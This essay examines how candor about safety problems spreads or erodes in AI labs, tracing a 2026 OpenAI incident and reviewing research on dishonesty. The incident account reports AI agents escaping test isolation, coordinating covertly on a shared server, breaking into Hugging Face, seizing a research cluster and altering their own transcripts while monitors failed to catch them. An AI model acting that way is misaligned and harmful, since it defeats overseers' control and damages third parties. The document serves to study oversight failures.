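# How candor about safety problems spreads or erodes inside AI development organizations

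## What candor about safety means and how a report travels inside an AI lab

AI labs are the companies that build the most capable AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are among the largest. Their staff train each model, test it for dangerous abilities and misbehavior, and use it to write code and run research, often before anyone outside the lab can use it. Outsiders see little of this work. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes external oversight of such internal use as limited. Senior managers cannot read every log, so they and outsiders both depend on employees to report the problems they find.

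Candor about safety means telling decision-makers what one knows about a safety problem, accurately, completely and in time for their decision. It fails through misreporting, which is stating something one knows to be false or misleading, or through withholding, also called silence, which is not passing on a problem one knows about. Timing is part of the definition because an accurate account that arrives the day after a release does little to help the people who had to decide on it.

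These definitions depend on what a person knows. An engineer who honestly judges a behavior harmless and is wrong has made a mistake but has still been candid. Misreporting and withholding are harder to tell apart. Suppose a tester runs a model 500 times, discards 40 runs as broken, and sees sabotage only in those 40. If the tester writes that no sabotage occurred in the remaining 460, that is misreporting, because the statement is true but misleading, whereas writing nothing at all is withholding. The decision-maker doesn't learn about the sabotage in either case, but a misleading statement at least gives others something to check against the logs.

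### Five steps from an observation to the outside world

In a hypothetical case, an engineer reads 200 transcripts from a training run and finds that in three of them the model switched off the process that records its actions. The cause could be a bug in the test setup or a model learning to avoid oversight. Before the public can learn about the finding, people at the lab have to notice it, report it, and triage it (judge how urgent it is and which team should handle it). Then someone with authority has to decide what to do, and the lab has to tell outsiders.

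The engineer belongs to a research team, the group that trains or tests the model, and research teams are well placed to notice problems. Problems can also surface through other channels. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) lists automated monitoring, employee escalation, user feedback, tips from regulators or the press, and reviews of activity on and off its platform. When a problem goes unnoticed, the reason is usually innocent. Nobody read the transcripts, or the automated monitor did not cover that run. OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that, until the summer of 2026, it did not monitor every run in which a model used tools. It is less clearly innocent to avoid looking because the answer might be unwelcome, though strictly a person who does so has nothing to withhold.

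Candor matters most in reporting. The engineer may keep quiet because three transcripts seem like thin evidence, or because the team needs the run to finish. The engineer may also write "some logging instability" instead of "the model disabled logging", which is misreporting if they know better. Even an honest report can fail, for instance if it is only a remark in a chat thread that nobody responsible reads. Escalation means passing a report to someone with the authority to stop or change the work, so telling a teammate over lunch does not count.

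Triage usually falls to on-call responders, staff who take turns answering alerts at any hour. OpenAI's incident response plan has procedures for deciding whether an event counts as an AI safety incident, how severe it is and which teams to notify. Responders can follow such a plan in good faith and still misjudge an event. In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke into another company's systems. According to OpenAI's technical report, on-call staff had looked into early warning signs before the incident and advised that the test could continue.

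OpenAI has since changed what responders are supposed to do when they are unsure. If its monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. But only an automated alert starts the 30-minute deadline, so a report from the engineer with three odd transcripts would not. For problems that employees spot, OpenAI promised a separate protocol, with escalation triggers based on severity and a clearer list of the teams that must respond. It reasoned in part that new kinds of model behavior do not fit neatly into the old categories of safety and security incidents. The disabled logging, for example, could plausibly be the responsibility of the security team, the alignment team (which works on making models behave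 as intended) or whoever maintains the test software, and each may reasonably assume that another is handling it.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff with relevant expertise, recommends safeguards, and company leadership can approve or reject its recommendations. A board committee, the Safety and Security Committee, oversees these decisions. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports that give its reasons for going ahead with a model. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, a research center on AI governance, Anthropic needs extra approval if it proceeds partly on the ground that it adds little to existing risk. Both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints directors, must then approve.

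By this point the engineer's finding has probably passed through several summaries, and any of their writers could have dropped the "three in 200". A manager who knowingly drops it so that the run can continue is misreporting or withholding, just as the engineer might have done. Unclear authority does similar damage even when everyone is honest. OpenAI's plan after the Hugging Face incident included clarifying who decides to pause activity, isolate systems, notify affected parties and approve a restart. If leaders hear the full finding and continue anyway, their decision may be reckless, but it isn't a failure of candor.

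A lab can lose many safety warnings even if nobody lies. In a hypothetical lab where noticing, reporting, triage and decision each work 90% of the time, independently of one another, about a third of warnings would be lost, because all four steps would work only 66% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

The last step, telling outsiders, is partly a legal duty. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires developers to send the state quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to describe how they have used a model. Charnock and colleagues point out that neither text specifies which facts about internal use developers should disclose. Their own list of suggested disclosures includes the channels through which staff report incidents. A lab's own staff determine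 whether an event meets the legal test for reporting, so regulators also rely on internal candor. Labs can also disclose more voluntarily. In September 2026 OpenAI published six accounts of unexpected or concerning model behavior with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, its procedure for tracking, investigating and disclosing such cases.

Outside evaluators, which are organizations independent of the lab that get access to its models, systems or incidents, offer a partial check on all this. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes one example. An employee of METR, which assesses risks from AI models, and an employee of Redwood Research, a safety research group, spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitors its own AI agents. They had access to the company's internal code and interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers.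 Their 61-page report went to OpenAI's researchers and security staff. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for external review of the company's Risk Reports.

In November 2026 OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that staff from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would work inside the company. Apollo Research wrote in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that it is sending six people for four months and has secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors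 can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors may ask to speak to further employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Still, an engineer who has not been approved would have a poor confidential route around a reluctant manager, because OpenAI would know about the contact before any substantive conversation took place.

### Measuring lies that nobody can see

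Almost no one has directly measured candor inside AI labs. Most of the numbers on dishonesty come from experiments that give people a small reason to lie and measure how much they do. *The Truth About Lies* (Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig, 2019) pooled 565 of these experiments, all of which gave participants private information and rewarded them for reporting it falsely.

In the die-roll task, the simplest to follow, a player rolls a die in private and reports the number. The experimenter pays $1 for a reported one, $2 for a two, and so on up to $6. Reporting a six doesn't prove that a player lied, because an honest player rolls a six a sixth of the time. Lying is easier to detect in a group, because honest reports should average about 3.5. Gerlach and colleagues give the example of a group whose reports average 4.2.

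If that group has 600 people, honest reports would cost the experimenter about $2,100, and these cost $2,520. The average of 600 fair rolls typically differs from 3.5 by about 0.07, and this group's average of 4.2 differs by ten times as much, so luck is not a serious explanation. With only 20 players, about one honest group in 25 would reach 4.2 by chance, so small experiments are much weaker evidence. Some of these 600 people lied, but how many?

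Perhaps 28% of them report a six whatever they roll. That makes 168 people, of whom about 28 really rolled a six and 140 lied. Or perhaps 420 of the 500 who rolled less than six each added one point. Both explanations give an average of 4.2, but a researcher can choose between them by looking at the distribution of reports. The first would produce about 240 sixes and 72 ones, and the second about 184 sixes and 16 ones. Either way, the researcher can estimate how much lying occurred but can't identify who lied.

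Effect sizes put differences like this on a common scale, such as percentage points or standard deviations. If 28% of players always claim a six, the share of sixes rises by 23 percentage points, from 17% to 40%. The standard deviation measures how widely individual results scatter around their average, and is about 1.7 points for a fair die. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. Here the average claim rises by 0.7 points, so d is 0.7 divided by 1.7, or about 0.4. Hedges' g is d corrected for small samples, which reduces it by about 4% when each of two groups has ten people. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. With bell-shaped scores, a d of 0.4 means that a random member of the higher group would outscore a random member of the lower one only about 61% of the time.

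In the matrix task, players get several grids of 12 numbers and look in each for the two that add up to 10, such as 4.56 and 5.44. When time runs out, they count their own successes and pay themselves, often $1 per solved grid. The experimenter compares their claims with the scores of a second group whose answers someone checks, or uses a hidden code to match each player's claim to that player's worksheet. The second method can identify individual liars, but it can also mislabel people who miscounted or believed a wrong answer was right. Gerlach and colleagues found that similar shares of people lie in the matrix and die-roll tasks, but liars exaggerate a good deal more in the die-roll task, possibly because a six is as likely as any other roll, while a perfect score on a hard puzzle looks suspicious.

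In the sender-receiver game, a lie has a visible victim, the receiver. The sender knows which of two options pays the receiver more, and sends a message that may be true or false. The receiver, who does not know the payoffs, then picks an option for both of them. Typically one player's gain is the other's loss. The experimenter sees each lie directly, but some senders tell the truth because they expect the receiver to disbelieve it. The experimenter scores them as honest, though their honesty is doubtful under the definition of misreporting used for an AI lab, which covers misleading statements.

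It is unclear how far these results apply to a workplace. Laboratory studies showed more dishonesty than field studies in the pooled data, and Gerlach and colleagues found substantial signs of publication bias, meaning that striking results are published more often than null results. Some well-known findings in this literature have also failed when other teams repeated the experiments. The larger problem is that these games measure small lies for money. A player knows the true number, must report something, and has no boss to fear. The engineer with the three transcripts does not know what they mean, has not been asked about them, and would gain no money by staying silent, only avoid some trouble. Because a die-roll player cannot choose silence, the task cannot measure withholding, and silence about an ambiguous risk is often the failure that people fear in a lab. The die-roll findings may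 still hold for such silence, but showing that would take separate evidence.

### Influence or selection

Much of the worry about candor is that its loss might spread among colleagues. This would be a peer effect, a change in one person's conduct caused by a colleague's conduct, and peer effects are hard to establish. Suppose 40% of the people on one team don't report problems they know of, compared with 10% on another. The people on the first team may have learned silence from one another. People who were already inclined to keep quiet may also have joined that team or stayed on it, which is selection. Or the whole team may answer to a manager who punishes bad news, in which case each of them would have gone quiet whatever their colleagues did.

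Selection can look like a habit spreading over time. Suppose five people on a team of 20 withhold problems, and over a year five of the candid members resign and aren't replaced. An annual survey would show the share who withhold problems rising from 25% to 33%, though nobody's behavior had changed. Separating or retraining a few people might help if silence spreads from person to person, but if candid staff are leaving, the lab needs to find out why, and retraining those who remain wouldn't address the cause.

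Experimenters avoid this problem by choosing at random which participants watch a colleague cheat. The two groups then start out alike on average, so a later difference too large to be luck comes from what they saw. Companies rarely assign people to teams at random. The nearest substitute is a transfer the employee did not choose, which lets a researcher compare the same person before and after the move. But the move usually also brings a new manager and new deadlines, and either could change how the person reports problems.

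## Tracing a lost warning: OpenAI's Hugging Face incident of 2026

Separating influence from selection requires comparing many reports from many teams, but a single incident can show where a warning got lost. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and OpenAI has documented the incident in unusual detail.

OpenAI was measuring how well the models could break into software, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. The models worked as agents, each working on its own task for long stretches without human direction. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart from one another and off the internet. The agents got around both restrictions by misusing a shared server that OpenAI had set up for installing software. Employees had seen parts of this behavior as early as May.

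### From the first sighting to the restart

In May, during training runs, agents began leaving notes for one another on the shared server. By May 26, some were also using the server to reach the internet. Around the same time, according to OpenAI's August 26 technical report, an internal team observed an agent using this improvised message board and saw instances of disallowed internet access. OpenAI has published almost nothing else about the sighting. It did not name the team or say whether the team told anyone.

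OpenAI's wording fits three explanations of how the warning was lost. The team may have recognized a problem and withheld it. It may have told a manager, who dismissed the behavior as minor during triage. Or it may have written a report somewhere that security staff never looked, and nobody escalated it. An innocent explanation is at least plausible, because models that cheat on their tasks are a familiar problem in training. According to OpenAI, most of this cheating just involves finding answers on public websites or in old versions of code. A team that saw an agent go online for a missing file could easily have assumed it was the same kind of cheating.

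On June 26 agents gained administrator control of the server. The next warning came on June 27, when a security tool flagged unusual probing of the research network. Responders investigated and got the explanation largely right. They traced the activity to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the server as a message board and as a route into the network. The on-call staff then advised that nobody needed to stop the run.

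This looks like weak triage on the published facts. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that anyone hid or distorted the finding, but OpenAI did not give the reasons for the advice or identify who received it. If a responder thought the activity was serious but called it minor to spare a colleague's experiment, that was misreporting. No published evidence suggests that this happened, but none rules it out. It is also unclear whether the on-call staff could have stopped the run themselves, though the word "advised" suggests that the decision belonged to someone else.

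The June 27 alert is easy to overlook in what OpenAI published. The dated timeline in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the blog post that accompanied the technical report, skips from June 26 to July 4. The technical report describes the alert in its main text but omits it from its table of key events, although both lists include later actions by security staff. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarized the report, writing that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on" several warning signs. The June 27 alert was one that OpenAI failed to act on, since the responders had found the message board and knew which test it came from.

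Late on July 4 the agents' heavy traffic knocked the server out. After an alert on July 5, responders found an unauthorized user account with lasting access, along with other signs of an administrator-level compromise. They took the server offline that day and revoked the agents' credentials. By July 6 OpenAI had blocked the known route to administrator access and told JFrog, which makes the server software, about the flaw. The security response was quick, but OpenAI wrote that the existence of the message board and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent" to the leaders responsible for incident detection and response.

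That is hard to reconcile with June 27. Two groups of employees had already seen the message board, including OpenAI's response staff only eight days earlier. So people working under those leaders probably knew about it, but the information did not reach the leaders. This could have happened simply because the case was closed. Once the on-call staff had decided that the run could continue, there may have been nothing left to hand over to the next shift. Deliberate silence would also explain it, but no published source describes a motive.

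Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on July 7. OpenAI has not published who approved the restart or what that person knew. If the approver relied on the leaders' picture of events, they would have known about a break-in through a flaw that engineers had since fixed, but not why the agents kept looking for ways out. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), and those made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents with tasks they could not solve would keep looking for another route. Just after midnight on July 8, Universal Time, they reached the internet again through the rebuilt server, and later that day they set up a new message board. Unclear authority may have contributed to the restart, but the approver would have lacked the same information even under a clear chain of command.

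Between July 11 and 13 the agents ran commands on Hugging Face's servers and took credentials and private data. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) noted that OpenAI was unaware of the attack while it was happening. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that someone had broken in. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the breach had affected its data, which is consistent with OpenAI not yet knowing the source. On July 19, 54 days after May 26 and 22 days after the on-call advice, another security alert led OpenAI to investigate. By then agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. On July 20 investigators found that credentials the agents had collected matched ones Hugging Face had already replaced. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day and the public on July 21.

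Telling outsiders was the fastest step, but that is only weak evidence of candor, because Hugging Face's investigators had already found the name of OpenAI's server in their own evidence. OpenAI could not have expected to stay quiet for long. The fuller explanation took another five weeks. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dodged questions on July 23 because the investigation was still under way, and that the company promised a technical report after its review. OpenAI kept that promise, and Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* pointed out that no rule required it to publish so much.

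### Pressure to release on time

OpenAI attributed the incident to both the models' behavior and human failings. It had not extended the safeguards on its public products to all its internal tests, and it had responded weakly to early warnings. In the technical report, it wrote that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In a blog post the same day, it wrote "should have" instead. It did not cite release schedules as a cause in either document.

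*OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the opening of a September 29 *New York Times* story in which two employees described warning top executives. Months before the incident, they had emailed the executives to say that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. According to the employees, the company added no security measures. The *Times* had seen messages from the exchange, so the account does not rest on memory alone.

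A Chinese summary of the same story, 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026), gives more detail. The two employees told the newspaper that staff had spent months raising concerns about testing, and that the company either ignored them or acted too slowly. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri answered that the company takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for them. He added that it had slowed some development work and recognized that it needed to improve its safety practices faster. His answer leaves open whether executives put the schedule ahead of the warning.

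If the employees' account is right, they did everything that candor requires by describing a weakness, months ahead of time, to people with the authority to fix it. In that case, the failure lay in what those people decided, and a better reporting culture would not have prevented it. The warning also turned out to be accurate. OpenAI has since acknowledged that its chain-of-thought monitors, automated systems that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, did not run on the evaluations involved in the incident.

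The emails concerned monitoring in general, and nothing published connects them to the sighting in May or the advice on June 27. Deadline pressure also doesn't explain that advice well, because most of the attack came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. A second model in the tests, GPT-5.6 Sol, did become a public product, but it accounted for only about 5% of the agents involved. Pressure could still have had an indirect effect, because employees who hear that executives answered a safety warning with a deadline may decide that the next odd transcript isn't worth an email. It's reasonable to suspect this kind of withholding, but nobody has shown that it happened here.

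The newspaper also described how OpenAI received security reports from outsiders. In July, researchers at the security firm Hacktron told the company that they had found a way into its systems. 凤凰网 relays that Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, used a shared Slack channel to disparage the lengths they had gone to, and later apologized. OpenAI paid them $6,500. In September, Patrick Wardle of the Objective-See Foundation reported a different flaw through the official channel, but the report stalled until he contacted Stuckey and friends at the company directly. Because both reports came from outsiders and concerned software flaws, they are indirect evidence about candor among employees.

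More testimony from staff could settle some of this, but speaking openly carries risks. The two employees were not authorized to talk to the press. In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, who contest the company's allegations against them. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) linked the three to the Hugging Face investigation.

### Which warnings the new rules would have caught

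OpenAI's planned severity triggers would have helped most with the sighting in May. They list behaviors that staff must escalate, including attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorized coordination between agents, both of which the internal team saw. With such a list, the team would not have had to decide for itself whether a few notes on a server mattered. Someone would still have had to make the report, though, and in August OpenAI was still developing the framework.

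The 30-minute rule is the change relevant to June 27, because it lets a run continue only if the alarm proves false. Responders had confirmed that this alarm was true, but judged that what the agents were doing wasn't serious enough to stop. The new rule removes most of that discretion. Had it applied, it would have paused the run two weeks before agents first executed commands on Hugging Face's machines.

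The rule may not have applied to the June 27 alert, which came from a network security tool, because OpenAI set it out for the most severe alerts from its chain-of-thought monitors. But OpenAI now requires those monitors on all training and evaluation runs in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools, so a monitor might well have raised its own alarm. OpenAI calculated that its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may overstate how well the system would catch a different kind of incident, since OpenAI used what it learned from this one to make its monitors better at spotting this kind of behavior.

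Clearer decision rights would have identified who was responsible for the restart on July 7. The clearer list of teams that must respond might also have brought in someone on July 5 who had heard about the message board, but only by luck, because OpenAI's outline of the new protocol includes no instruction to look for earlier reports about the same system. An approver with clear authority but the same incomplete information would probably also have restarted the tests. A searchable log of past alerts that someone must check before any restart would be a more direct remedy.

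No escalation rule would have made the employees' emails more effective, because the emails had already reached the company's top leaders. The requirement to monitor evaluations addresses the employees' complaint, but it was introduced only after the breach.

In late September, according to 凤凰网, OpenAI disclosed that the new safeguards had failed to stop its latest model from reaching the internet. A later review found earlier cases of unauthorized access that neither staff nor their monitors had noticed at the time. Better escalation would not have helped with those cases, because staff had nothing to report.

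### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI also let three outsiders study the incident. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt worked at OpenAI's offices for six days and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, was on contract to METR. The three took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000.

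OpenAI set the period under investigation as June 26 to July 13, which includes the on-call advice, the discovery of the compromise and the restart. But almost all the transcripts Wijk and colleagues read were from July 7 or later. The seven questions they had agreed to answer were about the agents and the test, including which models took part, what those models did and whether they tried to conceal it. The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes were out of scope. They discussed the agents' behavior and the data in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, but not who had told whom about the message board. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was not part of their job.

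The public documents leave open the most important questions about candor: whether the team in May reported what it saw, why the on-call staff advised against stopping the run, and who approved the restart and on what information. OpenAI said in August that it was still reviewing the processes and practices that had shaped its response.

Critics objected to the terms within days. On the forum LessWrong, one commenter under *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* called the team "way too small" and the scope far too narrow. Another argued that nobody should call the report independent, because OpenAI could redact it and refuse access next time. That commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access and editorial freedom given to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes. Obsolete's *The AI race was already out of control*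 criticized OpenAI for keeping investigators away from the most worrying event, the agents' takeover of its research cluster after the attack on Hugging Face. The investigators had said this event was out of scope.

The criticism of the scope is hard to answer, but OpenAI has a better record on access to data about the agents. It had planned a single two-day visit, and the roughly 285 transcripts it provided at first held only about 30% of the relevant activity. The investigators reported this limitation. OpenAI repeated their check on a larger sample, got a similar answer and invited them back for a third visit with far more data. They then picked 100 messages at random from the message board and traced 99 of them to agents in the new set. However, some agents had altered their own transcripts, and the investigators relied on an OpenAI model to analyze most of the material.

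OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the work. Wijk and colleagues stated at the top of the report that they had marked every redaction that was important to their conclusions. The marked redactions include details of how the main model was trained and used. Citing intellectual property, OpenAI also limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30, compared with more than 100 in the private version. Its feedback led to changes in emphasis and tone as well as corrections.

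The investigators disclosed a subtler pressure in a footnote. METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies, and they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in next time. They wrote that these concerns "impacted judgment calls" in drafting, editing and redaction, but they stood by their substantive claims. An employee who softens a report to stay on good terms with a manager faces much the same trade-off. But Wijk and colleagues told their readers about the pressure, so readers can allow for it when judging the report's tone.

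## Checking whether a study of dishonesty can be relied on

We can't tell from the published record of the Hugging Face incident whether employees learned from one another to stay silent. The experiments behind claims that dishonesty spreads vary a lot in quality, and at least one well-known paper on dishonesty contained fabricated data. Anyone who wants to base a policy on a number from this literature should first check five things about the study it came from.

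1. How many independent units did the researchers randomize? If they assigned whole rooms or teams to a condition, the number that counts is rooms or teams, not people.
2. Did they preregister the analysis, meaning that they filed a plan before seeing the data? Without a plan, researchers can try several analyses and report the one that worked.
3. Do the raw data still exist, and can outsiders examine them?
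4. Has another team repeated the experiment? A direct replication follows the original procedure. A conceptual replication tests the same idea by a different method, so it offers less support for the original numbers.
5. Did anyone test the finding at work, on something that employees really report?

Missing data or a failed direct replication is usually reason enough not to use a number, however small its p-value. A missing preregistration is less serious, particularly in older papers, because few psychologists preregistered studies before the 2010s. A finding that passes every check except the workplace check is good evidence about how people behave in games for small sums, and a lab can treat it as a reason to look for the same behavior among its own staff.

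### An actor who cheats in front of students

The best-known experiment on whether dishonesty spreads appears in the 2009 paper *Contagion and Differentiation in Unethical Behavior*. Gino, Ayal and Ariely gave 141 Carnegie Mellon students the matrix task, in which they had five minutes to work on 20 grids and earned $0.50 for each one they solved. Each student began with $10 in an envelope and returned whatever they had not earned. In the control condition, the experimenter checked the answers. In the other three conditions, students shredded their worksheets before paying themselves, so they could claim any score.

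Two of the shredding conditions included an actor posing as a student. About 60 seconds in, too soon for anyone to have finished honestly, he stood up, announced that he had solved everything, and soon left with the full $10. He wore either a plain T-shirt, to pass for a fellow Carnegie Mellon student, or a University of Pittsburgh T-shirt, which marked him as an outsider.

Nine of 37 students (24.3%) claimed a perfect score after the apparent fellow student cheated, compared with 1 of 28 (3.6%) after the outsider cheated. Average claims followed the same pattern, and students who watched the outsider claimed less than students who saw no actor. Gino and colleagues concluded that people copy cheaters from their own group and distance themselves from cheaters outside it. They also argued that a calculation of risk could not explain the gap, because students saw the actor's cheating go unpunished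 whichever T-shirt the actor wore.

The study's weak point is that the researchers assigned conditions to whole sessions and ran only 12 of them, or about three sessions per condition, with 8 to 14 students in each. Everyone in a session watched the same performance with the same people. If one of the plain T-shirt sessions happened to include a group of friends who found the performance funny, their behavior would look like an effect of the T-shirt. Randomizing 141 people individually can even out such accidents much better than randomizing 12 sessions.

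Statisticians measure this problem with the intraclass correlation, or ICC, which is the share of all variation in behavior that lies between groups rather than within them. At an ICC of 0, people in the same room resemble one another no more than strangers do. At 1, everyone in a room behaves identically. The ICC determines the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here m is the number of people per group. Dividing the total number of people by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent observations.

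Gino and colleagues did not report an intraclass correlation (ICC), so the ICCs used here are assumptions chosen to illustrate the size of the problem. With 12 people per session and an ICC of 0.05, the design effect is 1.55, and the 37 students are equivalent to about 24 independent observations. With an ICC of 0.2, the design effect is 3.2, and they are equivalent to about 12. The comparison of 9 in 37 with 1 in 28 gave a chi-square statistic of 5.27, above the usual significance threshold of 3.84. Dividing 5.27 by 1.55 gives 3.4, which is below the threshold. With sessions of 12, any ICC above roughly 0.034 would make the result non-significant.

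Gino and colleagues reported that differences between sessions were not significant. This is only mildly reassuring, because an experiment of this size would miss an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.05 more than half the time. It would also be strange to assume an ICC of zero when the hypothesis is that people in a room copy one another.

The comparison of average claims across all four conditions is more robust. Its F statistic, which compares the differences between conditions with the variation within sessions, was 26. An ICC of 0.2 would reduce it to about 6.5, still above the 4.1 needed for significance in a test based on 12 sessions. But this comparison includes the students who had no chance to cheat, so the result partly reflects the fact that people cheat when they can.

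The data are a bigger problem. In the Many Co-Authors project, researchers who published with Francesca Gino state who collected and held the data. Ariely and Ayal were the two co-authors who answered on the project's page *Living #135*. Both said that they had never had the raw data and that none are available for reproducing the results. Ayal said that Gino had been involved in collecting the data, and Ariely did not know whether she had.

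Gino's involvement matters because the three bloggers at Data Colada, who check published data for signs of error and fraud, have described evidence of fraud in five papers that Gino co-authored, most recently in Data Colada's *[141] Data Falsificada #5* (2026). Gino denies fabricating data, and the 2009 paper is not among the five. But its absence from that list is little reassurance, because nobody outside can examine its data.

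Ayal defended the finding by citing three conceptual replications, none of which repeated the original procedure with the actor and the T-shirts. Cialdini and colleagues' experiment on littering appeared in 1990, so it can support the general idea but cannot have replicated a 2009 result. Aksoy and Palma (2019) found more cheating when members of a person's own group could see them than when outsiders could, but they varied who was watching, not whom the participant saw cheating. Vives, Cikara and FeldmanHall (2022) come closest. By Ayal's account, they found that bad behavior by a member of one's own group licensed more of it, as long as it was not too extreme, while bad behavior by an outsider had the opposite effect.

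The idea is plausible enough to take seriously, but the 24.3% figure shouldn't be used in risk estimates. The evidence for contagion has to come from later peer experiments.

### Moral reminders in 19 laboratories

Gino and colleagues ran a second experiment, with 92 students in only six sessions. This time the actor asked aloud during the instructions whether it was OK to cheat, and the experimenter replied that students could do whatever they wanted. Students in these sessions claimed fewer solved grids than students who shredded their worksheets without hearing the exchange. The researchers reasoned that the question had made people think about honesty.

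That explanation drew on an earlier experiment by Mazar, Amir and Ariely (2008). Before the matrix task, they asked some students to write down as many of the Ten Commandments as they could remember, and others to list 10 books they had read in high school. Among students who could cheat, those who listed books claimed to have solved an average of 4.22 matrices, compared with 2.77 for those who recalled the Commandments. Cohen's d was 0.48, close to a medium effect. The paper had been cited more than 1,600 times by April 2018 and contributed to policy recommendations for President Obama.

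Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues (2018), in *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)*, repeated the experiment, and their replication had almost everything the 2009 contagion study lacked. The main analysis covered 4,674 students in 19 laboratories. The original authors supplied their materials and approved the protocol, each laboratory preregistered its version, and the data are public. The experimenters shuffled the booklets before handing them out, so students in the same room received different versions and were randomized individually rather than by room.

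Students who recalled the Commandments claimed 0.11 *more* solved grids than those who listed books, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.09 fewer to 0.31 more. Cohen's d was −0.04. The original difference of 1.45 grids is far outside that interval. The result varied between laboratories no more than chance would produce, and laboratories with more religious students did not show a larger effect. It is therefore hard to argue that the reminder works but the teams tried it on the wrong people.

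A defender of the original study could still object that there was little cheating to prevent in the replication. In 2008, students who listed books claimed 1.16 more grids when they could cheat than when they could not. In the replication the gap was 0.15, small enough to be chance. So Verschuere and colleagues did not rule out that some reminder might work where cheating is common. But that idea would need new evidence, because the 2008 experiment is no longer reliable evidence for it. According to Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke’s Dan Ariely retracted*, the journal attached an expression of concern to the 2008 paper in 2024, a formal warning to readers about whether its results replicate.

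A lab can easily put a sentence about integrity at the top of its incident form, but it has no good reason to expect more candid reports as a result. Honesty oaths ask people for an explicit promise, so they need separate evidence.

### Signing an honesty statement first

People usually sign tax returns and insurance forms at the end, after any lying has already happened. *Signing at the Beginning Makes Ethics Salient and Decreases Dishonest Self-reports* (Shu, Mazar and colleagues, 2012) proposed moving the signature to the top, and reported three studies, one of them a field experiment with a car insurer, in which people who signed first were more honest. Government agencies adopted the practice. A safety team could easily do the same by asking engineers to sign a statement of accuracy before they describe an incident.

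The finding failed to replicate before anyone published evidence of fraud. *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 4,559 participants, followed by a large, preregistered direct replication of the first 2012 study. None of them showed an effect of signing first. The team included all five researchers who wrote the 2012 paper. From March 2020, a careful reader had enough reason to drop the idea, whether or not the original data were sound.

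In the summer of 2021, Data Colada's *[98] Evidence of Fraud in an Influential Field Experiment About Dishonesty* presented evidence of fraud in the insurance data, based on an analysis done mostly by researchers who chose to stay anonymous. One of the original authors wrote, in a statement that The Volokh Conspiracy quoted, that he was "completely convinced" that the field experiment contained fraudulent data. Many Co-Authors' *Living #100* dates the retraction notice to September 13, 2021, 18 months after the failed replication. Two years later, Data Colada's *Clusterfake* described evidence of fraud in a second dataset in the same paper, from the first laboratory study.

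Who altered the data remains in dispute. Dan Ariely supervised the insurance experiment, and Big Think reported that he said he was the only author in contact with the insurer. He denies falsifying anything. In *About the investigation of my work*, Ariely (2024) wrote that a committee at Duke University had found no evidence that he falsified data or knowingly used falsified data, but had determined that he should have done more to keep faulty data out of the paper. Duke approved that statement for posting. The investigation is confidential, and a Duke spokesperson declined to discuss it, according to Poets & Quants (2026), so outsiders can't check how the committee reached its view.

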